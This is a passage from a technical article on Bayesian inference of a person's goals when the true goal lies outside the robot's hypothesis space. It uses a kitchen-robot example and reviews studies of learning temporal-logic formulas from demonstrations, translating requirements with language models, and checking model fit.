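The posterior can rise this high because Bayes' theorem divides each candidate's score by the sum of all the scores, so the probabilities add up to one however poorly the candidates fit the demonstrations. If all three formulas had made the demonstrations a thousand times less probable, the posterior would be the same.

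Suppose the list had included a fourth candidate that predicts glasses first in 80% of episodes. It would have led "glasses first" by 2.4 to 1 after 20 demonstrations, 9 to 1 after 50 and about 7,200 to 1 after 200. Although "glasses first" falls further behind this unlisted candidate, its posterior still approaches 1 because the division includes only the listed candidates.

A more careful prior would not help much. If the robot had started with odds of 100 to 1 against "glasses first", the 50 demonstrations would still have put that formula ahead by about 17 to 1. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, notes that for models with finitely many parameters, a wrong model is somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior, because the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate.

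### Where the posterior settles

A short calculation shows which formula ends up with the probability. Let P₀(x) be the probability that the principal really produces trace *x*, and let P(x | φ) be the probability that formula φ assigns to it. After *n* demonstrations, the logarithm of the odds between two formulas is

log [P(φ₁) / P(φ₂)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | φ₁) / P(xᵢ | φ₂)],

where the sum runs over the demonstrations. If these are independent draws from P₀, the law of large numbers applies, and the average term in the sum approaches its expected value. That value is

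D(P₀ ‖ φ₂) − D(P₀ ‖ φ₁), where D(P₀ ‖ φ) = Σ P₀(x) log [P₀(x) / P(x | φ)].

D is the KL divergence. The odds therefore grow roughly like

exp(*n* × [D(P₀ ‖ φ₂) − D(P₀ ‖ φ₁)])

in favor of the formula with the smaller divergence. On a finite list, the formula with the smallest divergence outgrows each of its rivals in this way, and its posterior probability approaches 1. If the true source is on the list, its divergence is zero and it comes out on top. If it is not, the least bad predictor comes out on top. The speed depends only on the differences between the divergences, so a list of uniformly terrible candidates can produce certainty as fast as a good one.

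In the kitchen, where the glasses go first 80% of the time, the divergences are 0.044 for "glasses first", 0.193 for "no order required" and 1.36 for "plates first". The two lowest differ by 0.148, so the odds of "glasses first" over "no order required" grow by about 16% with each demonstration.

In 1966, Berk became the first to study how posteriors behave under misspecification as data accumulate. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), he noted that the posterior gathers on the hypotheses with minimal KL divergence. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version of this result for very large hypothesis spaces and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates.

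- The observations are independent and come from one fixed source. A kitchen violates this if guests stay for a week and the plates go first many times in a row.
- The smallest divergence is finite. With ε = 0, a single plates-first demonstration would make the divergence of "glasses first" infinite and eliminate it.

The theorem then has two main conditions, one on the prior and one on the hypothesis space.

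- The prior gives enough probability to hypotheses close to the best one. On a finite list, any nonzero probability for the best formula is enough.
- The hypothesis space is not too complex, in the sense that a limited number of suitable sets can cover it. A finite list meets this condition automatically.

*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives a simpler proof and examples where the condition on the prior is not enough by itself. These complications concern infinite hypothesis spaces. For a finite template, even one with 200 million formulas, the short calculation above is essentially the whole argument. Independence is the assumption that real demonstrations are most likely to violate. Ramamoorthi and his co-authors also give what they describe as a preliminary result for observations that are independent but come from changing sources.

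The calculation also applies to likelihoods that are not proper probabilities, such as the simple check and the clause count of Shah and colleagues. The posterior still concentrates on the formula with the best average score, but that formula need not have the smallest KL divergence. Under the simple check with ε = 0.1, the 16 glasses-first demonstrations support "glasses first" and "no order required" equally, and each of the other four multiplies the odds of "no order required" by nine. The same 20 demonstrations therefore favor "no order required", the other wrong formula, by about 6,600 to 1.

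### How often somebody is waiting

Even with proper probabilities, "glasses first" does not always come out ahead. If *s* is the share of demonstrations in which the glasses go first, the two leading formulas tie when

*s* × log 1.8 + (1 − *s*) × log 0.2 = 0,

which gives *s* = log 5 / log 9, or about 73%. Above that share, the posterior gathers on "glasses first". Between 27% and 73%, it gathers on "no order required", and below 27% on "plates first". The table compares a share of 80% with a share of 70%.

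| Demonstrations | Glasses first in 80%: odds for "glasses first" | Glasses first in 70%: odds for "no order required" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 | 19 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 50 | 1,660 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 100 | 2.8 million to 1 | 1,260 to 1 |

The principal may have the same goal in both columns. The 70% share could come from a busier household, where somebody is waiting for the plates more often. A robot that observes the household on quiet weekdays may learn a strict rule, while one that observes it over a holiday may learn that the order does not matter. Both robots become more certain as they watch, although neither formula mentions the person who is waiting.

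The result also depends on the assumed noise rate, ε. If the engineer had assumed that people break their own rules only 1% of the time, the two formulas would tie at a share of about 85%. The 50 demonstrations that produced odds of 1,660 to 1 for "glasses first" would instead produce odds of about 130,000 to 1 for "no order required". At a share of 80%, the favored formula changes when ε is about 0.036, and an engineer would usually have to guess ε.

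### Posterior entropy and near ties

The entropy of a posterior is a common measure of how sure a system is about its answer. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and 1.58 bits when three formulas are equally probable. In the kitchen example, it falls to 0.28 bits after 20 demonstrations and to 0.007 bits after 50. Entropy here measures how evenly the robot has divided its probability among the three formulas, but not how much probability belongs outside the list, because the calculation gave none to anything else.

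Someone who does hold the rule "glasses first" but breaks it 10% of the time would typically put the glasses first in 18 of 20 demonstrations, which gives odds of about 1,570 to 1. The principal with the tradeoff produces slightly higher odds in 50 demonstrations. Nobody could tell from the posterior alone whether the robot had watched a rule-follower for three weeks or someone with no such rule for seven. Finding out requires comparing the formula's predictions with the principal's behavior.

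The posterior can also become certain when two candidates are equally bad. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. Neither is closer to the truth, so a sensible observer would remain undecided. But each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the odds start even and 100 tosses produce 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds become about a million to one in favor of 80%. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in about 37% of such series.

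The same can happen in the kitchen if the principal puts the glasses first about 73% of the time. In 100 demonstrations, there is about a one in five chance that the glasses come first at least 77 times, and about the same chance that they come first at most 69 times. At 77, the odds are about 3,800 to 1 for "glasses first", and at 69 they are about 11,000 to 1 for "no order required". In either case, the robot would be nearly certain of a formula, but which formula would depend on chance.

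Researchers have met this problem in other fields. Biologists who infer evolutionary trees from molecular sequences had long noticed implausibly high posterior probabilities. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, trace these to comparisons between models that are nearly equally wrong, where one model tends to get a high probability and the rest very low ones. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received almost all the probability although other measures of fit showed no large differences. These studies are not about human goals, but goal inference uses the same rule for updating probabilities, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid the problem.

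### Best prediction and least harm

A wrong formula would be acceptable if the formula with the smallest KL divergence were also the safest to act on. In the kitchen, whether it is depends on facts that the traces do not record. Suppose that leaving the glasses out while the plates are put away carries a 2% risk of breakage. At the earlier exchange rate of ten seconds of waiting per percentage point of risk, the principal considers this as bad as a 20-second wait. Somebody is waiting in one episode out of five. If putting the glasses away first would make that person wait more than 20 seconds, the principal puts the plates away first.

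The table gives the average loss per episode once the robot takes over the job, in seconds of waiting or the equivalent in breakage risk, for waits of 30 seconds and three minutes. Under "no order required", we assume the robot chooses an order at random.

| What the robot acts on | 30-second wait | Three-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses first | 6 | 36 |
| No order required | 13 | 28 |
| Plates first | 20 | 20 |
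| The principal's own tradeoff | 4 | 4 |

The demonstrations are identical in both cases, with the glasses first 80% of the time, so the posterior is identical too. With the short wait, "glasses first" is the best of the three formulas and only slightly worse than the principal's own rule. With the long wait, it is the worst of the three, and the least harmful is "plates first", which has almost no posterior probability.

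KL divergence is unaffected by this difference because it measures only how well a formula predicts the principal's actions. A plates-first demonstration counts against "glasses first" by the same amount whether the principal was saving someone half a minute or three minutes.

Better prediction would not remove the problem. If the robot estimated the noise rate along with the formula, it could settle on "glasses first" with ε = 0.2. This predicts the frequency of each order exactly, so its divergence is zero if whether people are waiting in one episode is independent of whether they are waiting in others. The costs in the table would stay the same, because the robot would still treat the principal's deliberate exceptions as mistakes and leave them out of its own plan.

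In some problems, a wrong model still leads to good decisions. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian method can recover the correct curve in a regression problem even if it wrongly assumes normally distributed errors. Grünwald and van Ommen use the term "KL-associated" for tasks in which the candidate with the smallest divergence is also the best one to use. Minimizing squared prediction error with standard linear models is such a task, but the table shows that choosing the order of glasses and plates is not.

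For tasks without this link, Grünwald and van Ommen suggest designing a new model or building the likelihood from a loss function, which measures how bad each error is. In the second approach, each candidate implies an action, and the candidate's weight falls exponentially with that action's loss on the observed data. This is sensible when an engineer knows the loss function. In goal inference, however, the robot is trying to infer the principal's loss function, so it would need the answer before it could set up the calculation.

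### Down-weighting the likelihood

The concentration theorem shows that the posterior settles on the best available predictor given unlimited data, but with finite data the posterior can favor much worse candidates. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated this with simulated data in which the model's error looks minor.

In their simplest case, the computer tosses a fair coin for every data point. On heads, it picks *x* at random between −1 and 1 and sets *y* to random noise around zero. On tails, it places the point exactly at (0, 0). The candidates are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and all of them wrongly assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere, when about half of the points have none. The candidates still include the correct curve, the flat line *y* = 0, and with a suitable noise level this line also has the smallest KL divergence. After 100 points, the average curve under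 the posterior still bends away from the flat line, because complicated polynomials hold much of the probability.

The main experiment replaced the polynomials with up to 50 separate input variables, of which only four mattered. For roughly the first 100 points, the average squared error was about three times that of the best candidate, and the posterior predicted smaller errors than it made. Performance then recovered, but this took longer with 100 input variables, so adding unnecessary complex candidates made the problem worse. When the noise really was equally strong everywhere, standard Bayesian inference performed very well.

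Bayesian prediction averages the candidates' predictions, weighted by the posterior, and an average of wrong candidates can predict better than any one of them. In the kitchen, giving 75% of the weight to "glasses first" and 25% to "no order required" predicts glasses first with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is the true probability. The posterior soon moves away from such a mixture when there are only three formulas, but with very many candidates it can keep shifting to other mixtures that predict well.

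In the regression problem, the mixture of complicated curves predicts the points at (0, 0) very precisely. It predicts worse than the flat line elsewhere, but it gains more at (0, 0) than it loses. Bayes' theorem therefore keeps giving high posterior weight to a collection of curves that are individually poor. The later journal version, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* by Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), identifies this effect as the cause of the failure. They call it hypercompression because the mixture could encode the data in fewer bits than the best single candidate.

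The experiment is consistent with the concentration theorem. With a finite number of input variables, the theory implies that the posterior eventually recovers, as it did in the simulations. The theorem's conditions no longer hold when the number is unlimited, and the simulations suggest, but do not prove, that the posterior might then never recover. Grünwald and Langford had proved in 2007 that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem. A grammar that allows formulas of any length also has unlimited complexity, so it could fail in the same way, though the regression experiments do not test this.

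The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to reduce the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

P(φ | D, η) ∝ P(φ) × P(D | φ)^η.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Values in between give a tempered posterior.

η is hard to choose. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a series of values, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered posterior from the points seen so far. It then calculates the average loss when a single candidate drawn from that posterior predicts the next point. The algorithm adds up these losses and keeps the η with the smallest total. Because it scores candidates one at a time, a mixture's good predictions cannot make up for bad predictions by the individual candidates.

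In the regression experiments, SafeBayes typically chose an η of about 0.4. Its predictions were far better than those of standard Bayesian inference when the model was wrong, and only slightly worse in the main experiment when the model was right. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods failed because it again favored the mixture. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they picked an unusually nasty case and that further study is needed on how often real data cause such failures. The result is good evidence that the posterior can miss the best candidate on its list, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens in goal inference.

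For the kitchen robot, tempering changes little. With η = 0.4, 50 demonstrations count as 20, so the odds for "glasses first" fall from 1,660:1 to 19:1, but after 125 demonstrations they are back at 1,660:1. Since the priors are equal, no value of η above zero changes which formula is most probable.

SafeBayes would also be unlikely to choose a low η here. It chooses a low η when the posterior remains spread over candidates that make different predictions, but in the kitchen example the posterior quickly concentrates on one formula. It would be more likely to lower η in the fair coin example, where the two hypotheses can repeatedly overtake each other in probability.

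Tempering can thus help a system find the best candidate on its list and be less overconfident until it does, but it cannot add a candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen write that after lowering η "we cannot hope that our model of reality has improved", since the model has not changed. They also think that in many cases the right response to a large discrepancy between model and data is to devise a more realistic model. For the robot, this would mean adding a hypothesis that mentions the person waiting for the plates.

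## Wrong formulas found in experiments

The kitchen robot's mistakes were calculated from invented numbers, but researchers have also recorded wrong formulas in real experiments. Some turn a habit into a rule, some weaken a requirement until it forbids very little, and some miss the structure of the task altogether. In nearly every experiment, the researchers knew the correct formula and had made sure the system could express it. The results therefore show what wrong formulas look like, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when the goal is missing from the grammar.

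### Habits hardened into rules

In the dinner-table study of Shah and colleagues, six participants set a table 71 times in total. The menu determined which of eight pieces a participant had to place: two plates of different sizes, a bowl, a mug, a glass for water, and a knife, fork and spoon. The correct formula requires an order only for the two plates and the bowl. The researchers ran the inference on demonstration sets of different sizes under two priors, the one that breaks sequences at random and the one that arranges subtasks in trees.

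With random breaks, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With trees, the inferred formulas contained extra ordering rules. Even after all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula required the fork to be in place before the spoon. Shah and colleagues found that only four of the demonstrations broke this order. The other 67 may not all reflect a habit of placing the fork first, because a meal that needs only one of the two pieces can satisfy the rule automatically.

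The true goal was inside this grammar, and both priors gave it some probability. The study therefore shows the form of the error, but a missing goal did not cause it. The actual cause is hard to determine. The correct formula has 12 clauses and the wrong one 13, so under the clause-counting likelihood each compliant demonstration doubles the odds of the wrong formula. If ε enters the calculation exactly as Shah and colleagues print it, each exception divides the odds by about 40, and the wrong formula leads by

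2⁶⁷ / 40⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹³ to 1.

If ε is instead a penalty on the logarithmic scale, one exception lowers a formula's score by more than all 67 compliant demonstrations raise it. The correct formula should then have ranked first, which would mean that the sampler failed to find it in 10,000 draws.

The study scores a formula by dividing the number of clauses it shares with the correct formula by the number that appear in either, so the fork rule lowers the score only from 100% to 12/13, or about 92%. Shah and colleagues also classify such rules as "extra" rather than "incorrect", because they over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behavior. That is reasonable when every piece is available, but if the fork is missing, the formula forbids the robot to put down the spoon. A robot that used the formula to judge other people's work would also wrongly reject four of the 71 demonstrations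 it had learned from.

In a simulation with five waypoints and no required order, the correct formula ranked first under both priors after ten demonstrations, although the posterior under the tree prior still contained more unnecessary ordering rules. When a simulated agent has no preferred order, the learner has no habit to mistake for a rule, so such tests probably underestimate how often this error would occur with people.

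The same method picked up unnecessary rules from simulated air-combat exercises. An expert acting as mission commander labeled 24 missions according to whether they achieved three objectives, one of which was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The inferred formula for this objective also required shooting down 75% of the enemy fighters and releasing the strike aircraft's weapons. Shah and colleagues note that the objective required neither, and that the model included them because they often occurred in missions that achieved it. A mission that turned back early without losses would meet the objective but violate the formula. Yet the formula scored 0.959 on the 24 missions, where 1 means perfect agreement with the expert.

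### Requirements weakened until they say little

A weak formula accepts every trace that a stricter version accepts, so acceptable demonstrations alone can never rule it out. This explains why Shah and colleagues' simple check favored uninformative formulas in their four-waypoint simulation. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) notes that if a learner requires only that the demonstrations be possible under the formula, even a formula that is true of every trace will pass.

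The size principle is one remedy. That paper uses another, assuming that the demonstrator also tries to keep some quantity low, such as path length. A detour through one region before entering another is then evidence for an ordering rule, if a shorter path would have been available without the rule. This inference can be wrong if the assumption is wrong, for example if the demonstrator took the longer route for the view.

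Systems that translate a person's words into formulas can weaken a requirement too, because ordinary language often doesn't specify timing. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested their translator, REQ2LTL, on 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems. REQ2LTL uses a language model to break each requirement into a tree of conditions and time expressions, then applies fixed rules to turn the tree into LTL. With GPT-4o, 99 of the 112 formulas were correct. Ma and colleagues attribute the errors to requirements that were ambiguous or left out context.

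Their main example is a requirement that the control system start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command and ultimately bring the deviation below two degrees. The translator used "eventually" for both parts:

G(command → (F adjusting ∧ F small deviation)).

A system that waits an hour before it starts to turn satisfies this formula. Ma and colleagues conclude that language models tend to fall back on a loose "eventually" when the text gives no clear timing. But they describe only this case in detail, and GPT-4o made the opposite mistake when they asked it directly for a formula. The requirement allowed the navigation system some time to select one of four outputs, but GPT-4o left out the "eventually", so its formula required the output at once. The evidence supports the claim that models handle unstated timing badly, but it doesn't establish that they always err on the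 loose side.

The translator's formula is too weak, but the experts' correction may not express what the engineers wanted either. The experts replaced the first "eventually" with "next", so the adjustment must start exactly one step after the command. If a step lasts a millisecond, the craft may be physically unable to comply, and if it lasts a minute, the rule allows a long delay. The reference formula replaces the vague norm "as soon as possible" with a threshold, as the German traffic formalizations did.

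Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six language models from 2025 on 15 requirements taken from seven real documents. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, and the researchers judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

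The requirement with the worst results allows a manual override except under two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only about 17% of the formulas for it were correct, and four of the six models failed in all five attempts. Newcomb and Ochoa give this formula from GPT 5-mini as typical:

G((*a* ∧ ¬*e* ∧ ¬*h*) → X *p*).

The formula means that whenever automatic selection is active (*a*) and neither EMCON (*e*) nor HERO (*h*) applies, the override is permitted at the next step (*p*). When EMCON applies, the "if" part is false, so the formula is satisfied at that step whether or not the system permits the override. The formula therefore does not constrain the system in the cases where the requirement forbids something.

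In this study, formulas appear to have been too weak more often than too strong. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 32 cases of missing logic, 23 in which a formula could be true although the requirement was violated, and seven in which a formula added an implication that the requirement did not contain. These counts overlap because some formulas had several errors. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. Newcomb and Ochoa expect the error patterns to persist in later versions, but a test of a single generation of models cannot confirm that.

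### Structure missed altogether

A learner can also return a formula that captures none of the task's structure. Shah and colleagues compared their method with TempLogIn, a formula learner published by Kong, Jones and Belta in 2017. TempLogIn examines all candidates of one length before trying longer ones. On the waypoint simulations, it took 33 minutes to finish with a limit of three clauses, and the resulting formulas did not capture what must always hold, which waypoints the agent must reach, or the order of the visits. With limits of five and ten clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours.

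This does not show that TempLogIn's grammar is too small, because more clauses might have been enough. But the system cannot infer a goal that its search never reaches, even if the grammar can express it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TempLogIn, which has to derive its propositions from the recorded signals, while Shah and colleagues supply theirs. Their template also contains the three kinds of behavior that the simulation used.

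Language models usually recover the propositions and then combine them incorrectly. When Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate the 112 spacecraft requirements without examples or intermediate steps, it found 98.5% of the relevant propositions but produced only 49 correct formulas. One requirement said that the system must average the angles from two navigation modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula uses "until", so that averaging continues until one of these events occurs. GPT-4o left out "until" and instead listed the absence of both events as conditions alongside the use of two modules.

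This reference formula also has a problem. Because "until" requires its second event to happen, a mission in which both modules work throughout and GPS never returns would violate the formula, but the requirement doesn't seem to demand that either event occur. GPT-4o's formula accepts such a mission, although Ma and colleagues count that formula as wrong. Some of the measured error may therefore come from mistakes in the reference formulas, even though two annotators translated each requirement and a senior engineer reviewed the translations.

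In the study by Newcomb and Ochoa, the models also had trouble with a rule that the user who starts a phone call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Only about 27% of the formulas were correct, and many covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. The rule is short, but it gives different people different permissions. The models were correct every time on a longer requirement to repeat a failed attempt until one of several conditions is met, probably because its wording closely matches "if" and "until".

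Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, report much lower accuracy on a larger and more varied collection of about 219,000 requirements from 13 fields. They kept a tenth of the requirements for testing. Their system combines a language model with a program that rejects formulas that are contradictory or that every trace satisfies. Only 27.8% of its outputs were logically equivalent to the reference. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4% with five examples.

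The checks caught 28.4% of the errors, including the 7.4% that were formulas that are always true. The other 71.6% were formulas that some traces satisfy and others violate, but that mean something different from the reference. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of these by hand. In 41%, the system had attached an operator to the wrong part of the formula, e.g. by writing (*p* U *q*) → *r* instead of *p* U (*q* → *r*). In another 28%, it had confused similar temporal operators, such as "until" and the weaker version in which the second event need not happen.

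The 27.8% and 63–83% figures from the two 2026 studies cannot be compared directly. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models define their own propositions and accepted any formula they judged faithful to the requirement. Quansah and Bonnah supplied the propositions and required exact equivalence to one reference formula, so a formula that captured a different but defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence counted as an error.

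### Agreement with every label so far

Some wrong formulas fit everything the system has seen and differ from the goal only in a new situation. Roy and Huang give an example with their delivery robot, which must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one stage, their learner's best hypothesis is

G(pickup → F X deliver),

which requires only that some delivery follow each pickup. This formula agrees with every trace that the simulated user has labeled so far. The learner then presents a new trace, "pickup, pickup, deliver". The hypothesis accepts it because one delivery comes after both pickups, but the user rejects it, and the correct formula takes over.

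If the learner had stopped one question earlier, its formula would have allowed the robot to collect a second object while still carrying the first. Passive observation might never have revealed the mistake, since a principal who always delivers before the next pickup produces only traces that satisfy both formulas. In this run the learner needed 16 labels, including the two it started with.

Questions of this kind can eliminate wrong formulas only if a better one is among the candidates. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) studies when a finite set of labeled examples is enough to single out a formula within a chosen class. If the goal lies outside that class, the same examples may still rule out all but one formula in it, and the remaining formula will be wrong.

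### Tests with the goal outside the grammar

No published experiment appears to deliberately place the true goal outside a temporal-logic grammar and record which formula the system infers. Researchers usually score a learner by comparing its formula with a correct one, so a correct formula has to exist. Fahim and colleagues judge their learner by how closely its results match known LTL formulas. Roy and Huang's learner identified all 36 of its targets when it compared every remaining candidate, but every target was in the class it searched.

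Studies of translation also remove such cases before testing. Ma and colleagues excluded requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because they considered LTL unable to express them. Newcomb and Ochoa chose requirements that correspond to common LTL patterns. Both studies' error rates therefore apply to requirements already screened for expressibility in LTL.

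The air-combat exercises come closest to an exception, because nobody knew the correct formulas for the commander's judgments. One objective, to "gain and maintain air superiority", is fairly vague. On missions it had not learned from, Shah and colleagues' method scored 0.674 on this objective and 0.877 on the one about friendly losses, which has an exact threshold. But with the tree prior, it scored only 0.676 on the concrete objective of destroying an assigned target. With 24 missions, these differences are too weak to show that vagueness caused the lower score.

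Shah and colleagues could also have run the missing experiment by keeping the prior that they dropped from one simulation because it excluded the true formula. That prior allows only complete sequences of all five waypoints, although the agent has to visit only three of them in order. If the agent can reach every waypoint, 20 complete sequences respect the required order of the three. If it uses all 20 equally often, each sequence fits only one demonstration in 20. The 20 candidates are then tied in the long run, as in the fair coin example, and chance determines which one leads after a finite number of demonstrations. Whichever sequence the robot inferred, it would reject 95% of the agent's acceptable runs.

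## Testing whether any formula explains the behaviour

A robot that settled on one of the 20 complete waypoint sequences could discover its mistake by watching a few more runs, since nearly all of them would violate its formula. The posterior would not reveal the problem, because the other 19 sequences would fail just as often. The robot needs a test of absolute fit, which checks whether even the best formula on the list would plausibly have produced the behavior.

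### The posterior predictive check

Statisticians often test absolute fit with a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the inferred model. For a robot with a posterior over formulas, the steps are:

1. Choose a number that summarizes the demonstrations, such as how many of them put the plates first.
2. Draw a formula from the posterior and use it, together with its noise rate, to simulate as many episodes as the robot observed.
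3. Compute the same number for the simulated episodes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and record how often the simulated number is at least as extreme as the real one.

If this share is very small, the formulas that the robot believes in do not explain the behavior, however high their posterior probability is.

If "glasses first" is correct, each kitchen episode has probability ε = 0.1 of being a plates-first exception, so we can calculate the probabilities in the table without simulation. We assume that the glasses go first in 80% of the demonstrations. The last two columns give the probability, under "glasses first", of seeing at least as many exceptions as the demonstrations contain.

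| Demonstrations | Exceptions | Posterior of "glasses first" | Probability if ε = 0.1 | Probability if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.997 | 0.042 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.9994 | 0.025 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 20 | over 0.999999 | 0.002 | 0.54 |

A full check would also give some weight to "no order required", under which plates-first episodes are common. This would raise the 0.13 to about 0.18 and hardly change the other values.

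After 20 demonstrations, four exceptions are not unusual enough for the check to flag a problem, although the posterior is already at 0.95. With the usual 5% threshold, the check needs about 40 demonstrations. By then, a robot that relied on the posterior would have been acting on the wrong formula for some time. The check eventually flags a problem because the real exception rate is 20%, rather than the assumed 10%.

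The check tests a formula together with an assumption about how people act on it, so a flag doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In the busier household, where the glasses go first 70% of the time, the posterior favors "no order required", which we modeled as a coin toss between the two orders. A coin toss would produce 15 or fewer plates-first episodes in 50 only about 0.3% of the time, so the check flags this formula as well. But a person who doesn't care about the order, and usually reaches for the glasses first out of habit, would trigger the same flag even though the formula describes their goal correctly.

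The second step also requires a likelihood that can generate traces. The simple check used by Shah and colleagues cannot do this, because its values are not proper probabilities. To test formulas this way, a designer would first have to model how a principal chooses among all the traces that satisfy a formula.

### When noise absorbs the mismatch

If the robot estimates ε along with the formula, the estimate of ε settles near 0.2, and the last column of the table applies. Counting exceptions will then never reveal the mismatch.

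Learning ε also makes the robot more certain of the wrong formula. If every value of ε between 0 and 0.5 starts out equally probable, the 50 demonstrations favor "glasses first" over "no order required" by about 4,300 to 1, compared with 1,660 to 1 when ε was fixed at 0.1.

A different summary of the same demonstrations can still expose the problem. Suppose the robot had recorded how long anyone would have had to wait for the plates in each episode, and the ten exceptions had the ten longest waits. If the exceptions were random lapses, the probability of this would be about one in ten billion, since there are about ten billion ways to choose 10 episodes out of 50. The probability that at least eight of the exceptions would be among the ten longest waits is still only about one in 290,000.

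A trace that contains only *g* and *p* does not include waiting times, so they are available only if someone thought to record them. But any robot that keeps its demonstrations in sequence can use the order of the episodes. If guests stayed for ten days and all ten exceptions came in one unbroken run, the probability of such a run under random lapses would be about one in 250 million.

A robot that tests many summaries will raise false alarms. With 20 unrelated summaries and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one is about 64%. The patterns above are so improbable that they would survive any reasonable correction for this, but weaker ones might not. Even a clear pattern has more than one explanation. The principal may have decided that long waits matter more than glasses, or may get flustered and make mistakes when somebody is standing there.

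### Situational confidence

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, made the question of absolute fit part of the inference itself. Their robot describes goals by weights on features instead of formulas. Each trajectory *x* of the robot's arm has a list of feature values Φ(x), such as how far the cup stays from the table. A candidate goal θ gives each feature a weight, and the cost of a trajectory is the weighted sum θ·Φ(x). A person with goal θ then produces trajectory *x* with probability

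P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over the alternative trajectories x′.

The number β determines how closely the person's behavior should follow the goal. When β is zero, all trajectories are equally probable, and when it is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the cheapest one. Many methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it along with the goal, so each demonstration updates a joint belief:

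b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × b(θ, β).

If a demonstration is close to optimal under some θ, a high β explains it well. If it looks arbitrary under every θ, any high β would make it improbable, so the belief shifts to the lowest values of β. Bobu and colleagues therefore interpret β as the robot's situational confidence, a measure of how well its best hypothesis explains the person's input. They keep the length of θ fixed because otherwise doubling all the weights and halving β would give the same predictions, so β would have no definite meaning.

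The test raises a flag when the most probable value of β is below a preset threshold for every candidate θ, so one good explanation is enough to prevent a flag. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated trajectories to set the threshold. A low β also limits what the robot learns. When β is zero, the demonstration is equally probable under all goals, so the robot's belief about θ does not change. With a high fixed β, the same demonstration would have pushed the robot towards whichever goal explained it least badly.

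### Experiments with a robot arm

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It allowed 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. For the sum over alternatives, it used 1,500 trajectories obtained by optimizing random weightings of the features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice.

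| Instruction to participants | Could the three features express it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the arm away from the laptop | Yes | Correct goal, with high confidence from 10 of the 12 single demonstrations |
| Keep the arm away from your own body | No | No goal favored, lowest values of β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | In some cases, high confidence in the goal "avoid the laptop" |
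| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, correct goal from all 12 together |

The method worked as intended in the first two cases. When the robot pooled all 12 demonstrations of avoiding the laptop, β peaked at about 1 instead of 100 because two participants had come too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the right goal.

In the third case, the test can miss that the true goal is outside the grammar. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop, so "avoid the laptop" explained them well even though it was the wrong goal. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, and these demonstrations produced low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, β was low again, although "avoid the laptop" was still slightly favoured. More data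 helped only because the participants happened to choose different paths.

In the fourth case, the robot's confidence was too low. The feature adds up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best trajectory lowers the cup to the table at once and then moves it along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as noise. A low β can therefore mean that the person and the engineer have different ideas of how to "stay close to the table", even when the feature is on the list.

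Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The joint inference is too slow for this, so they estimate β from the push alone:

β̂ = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

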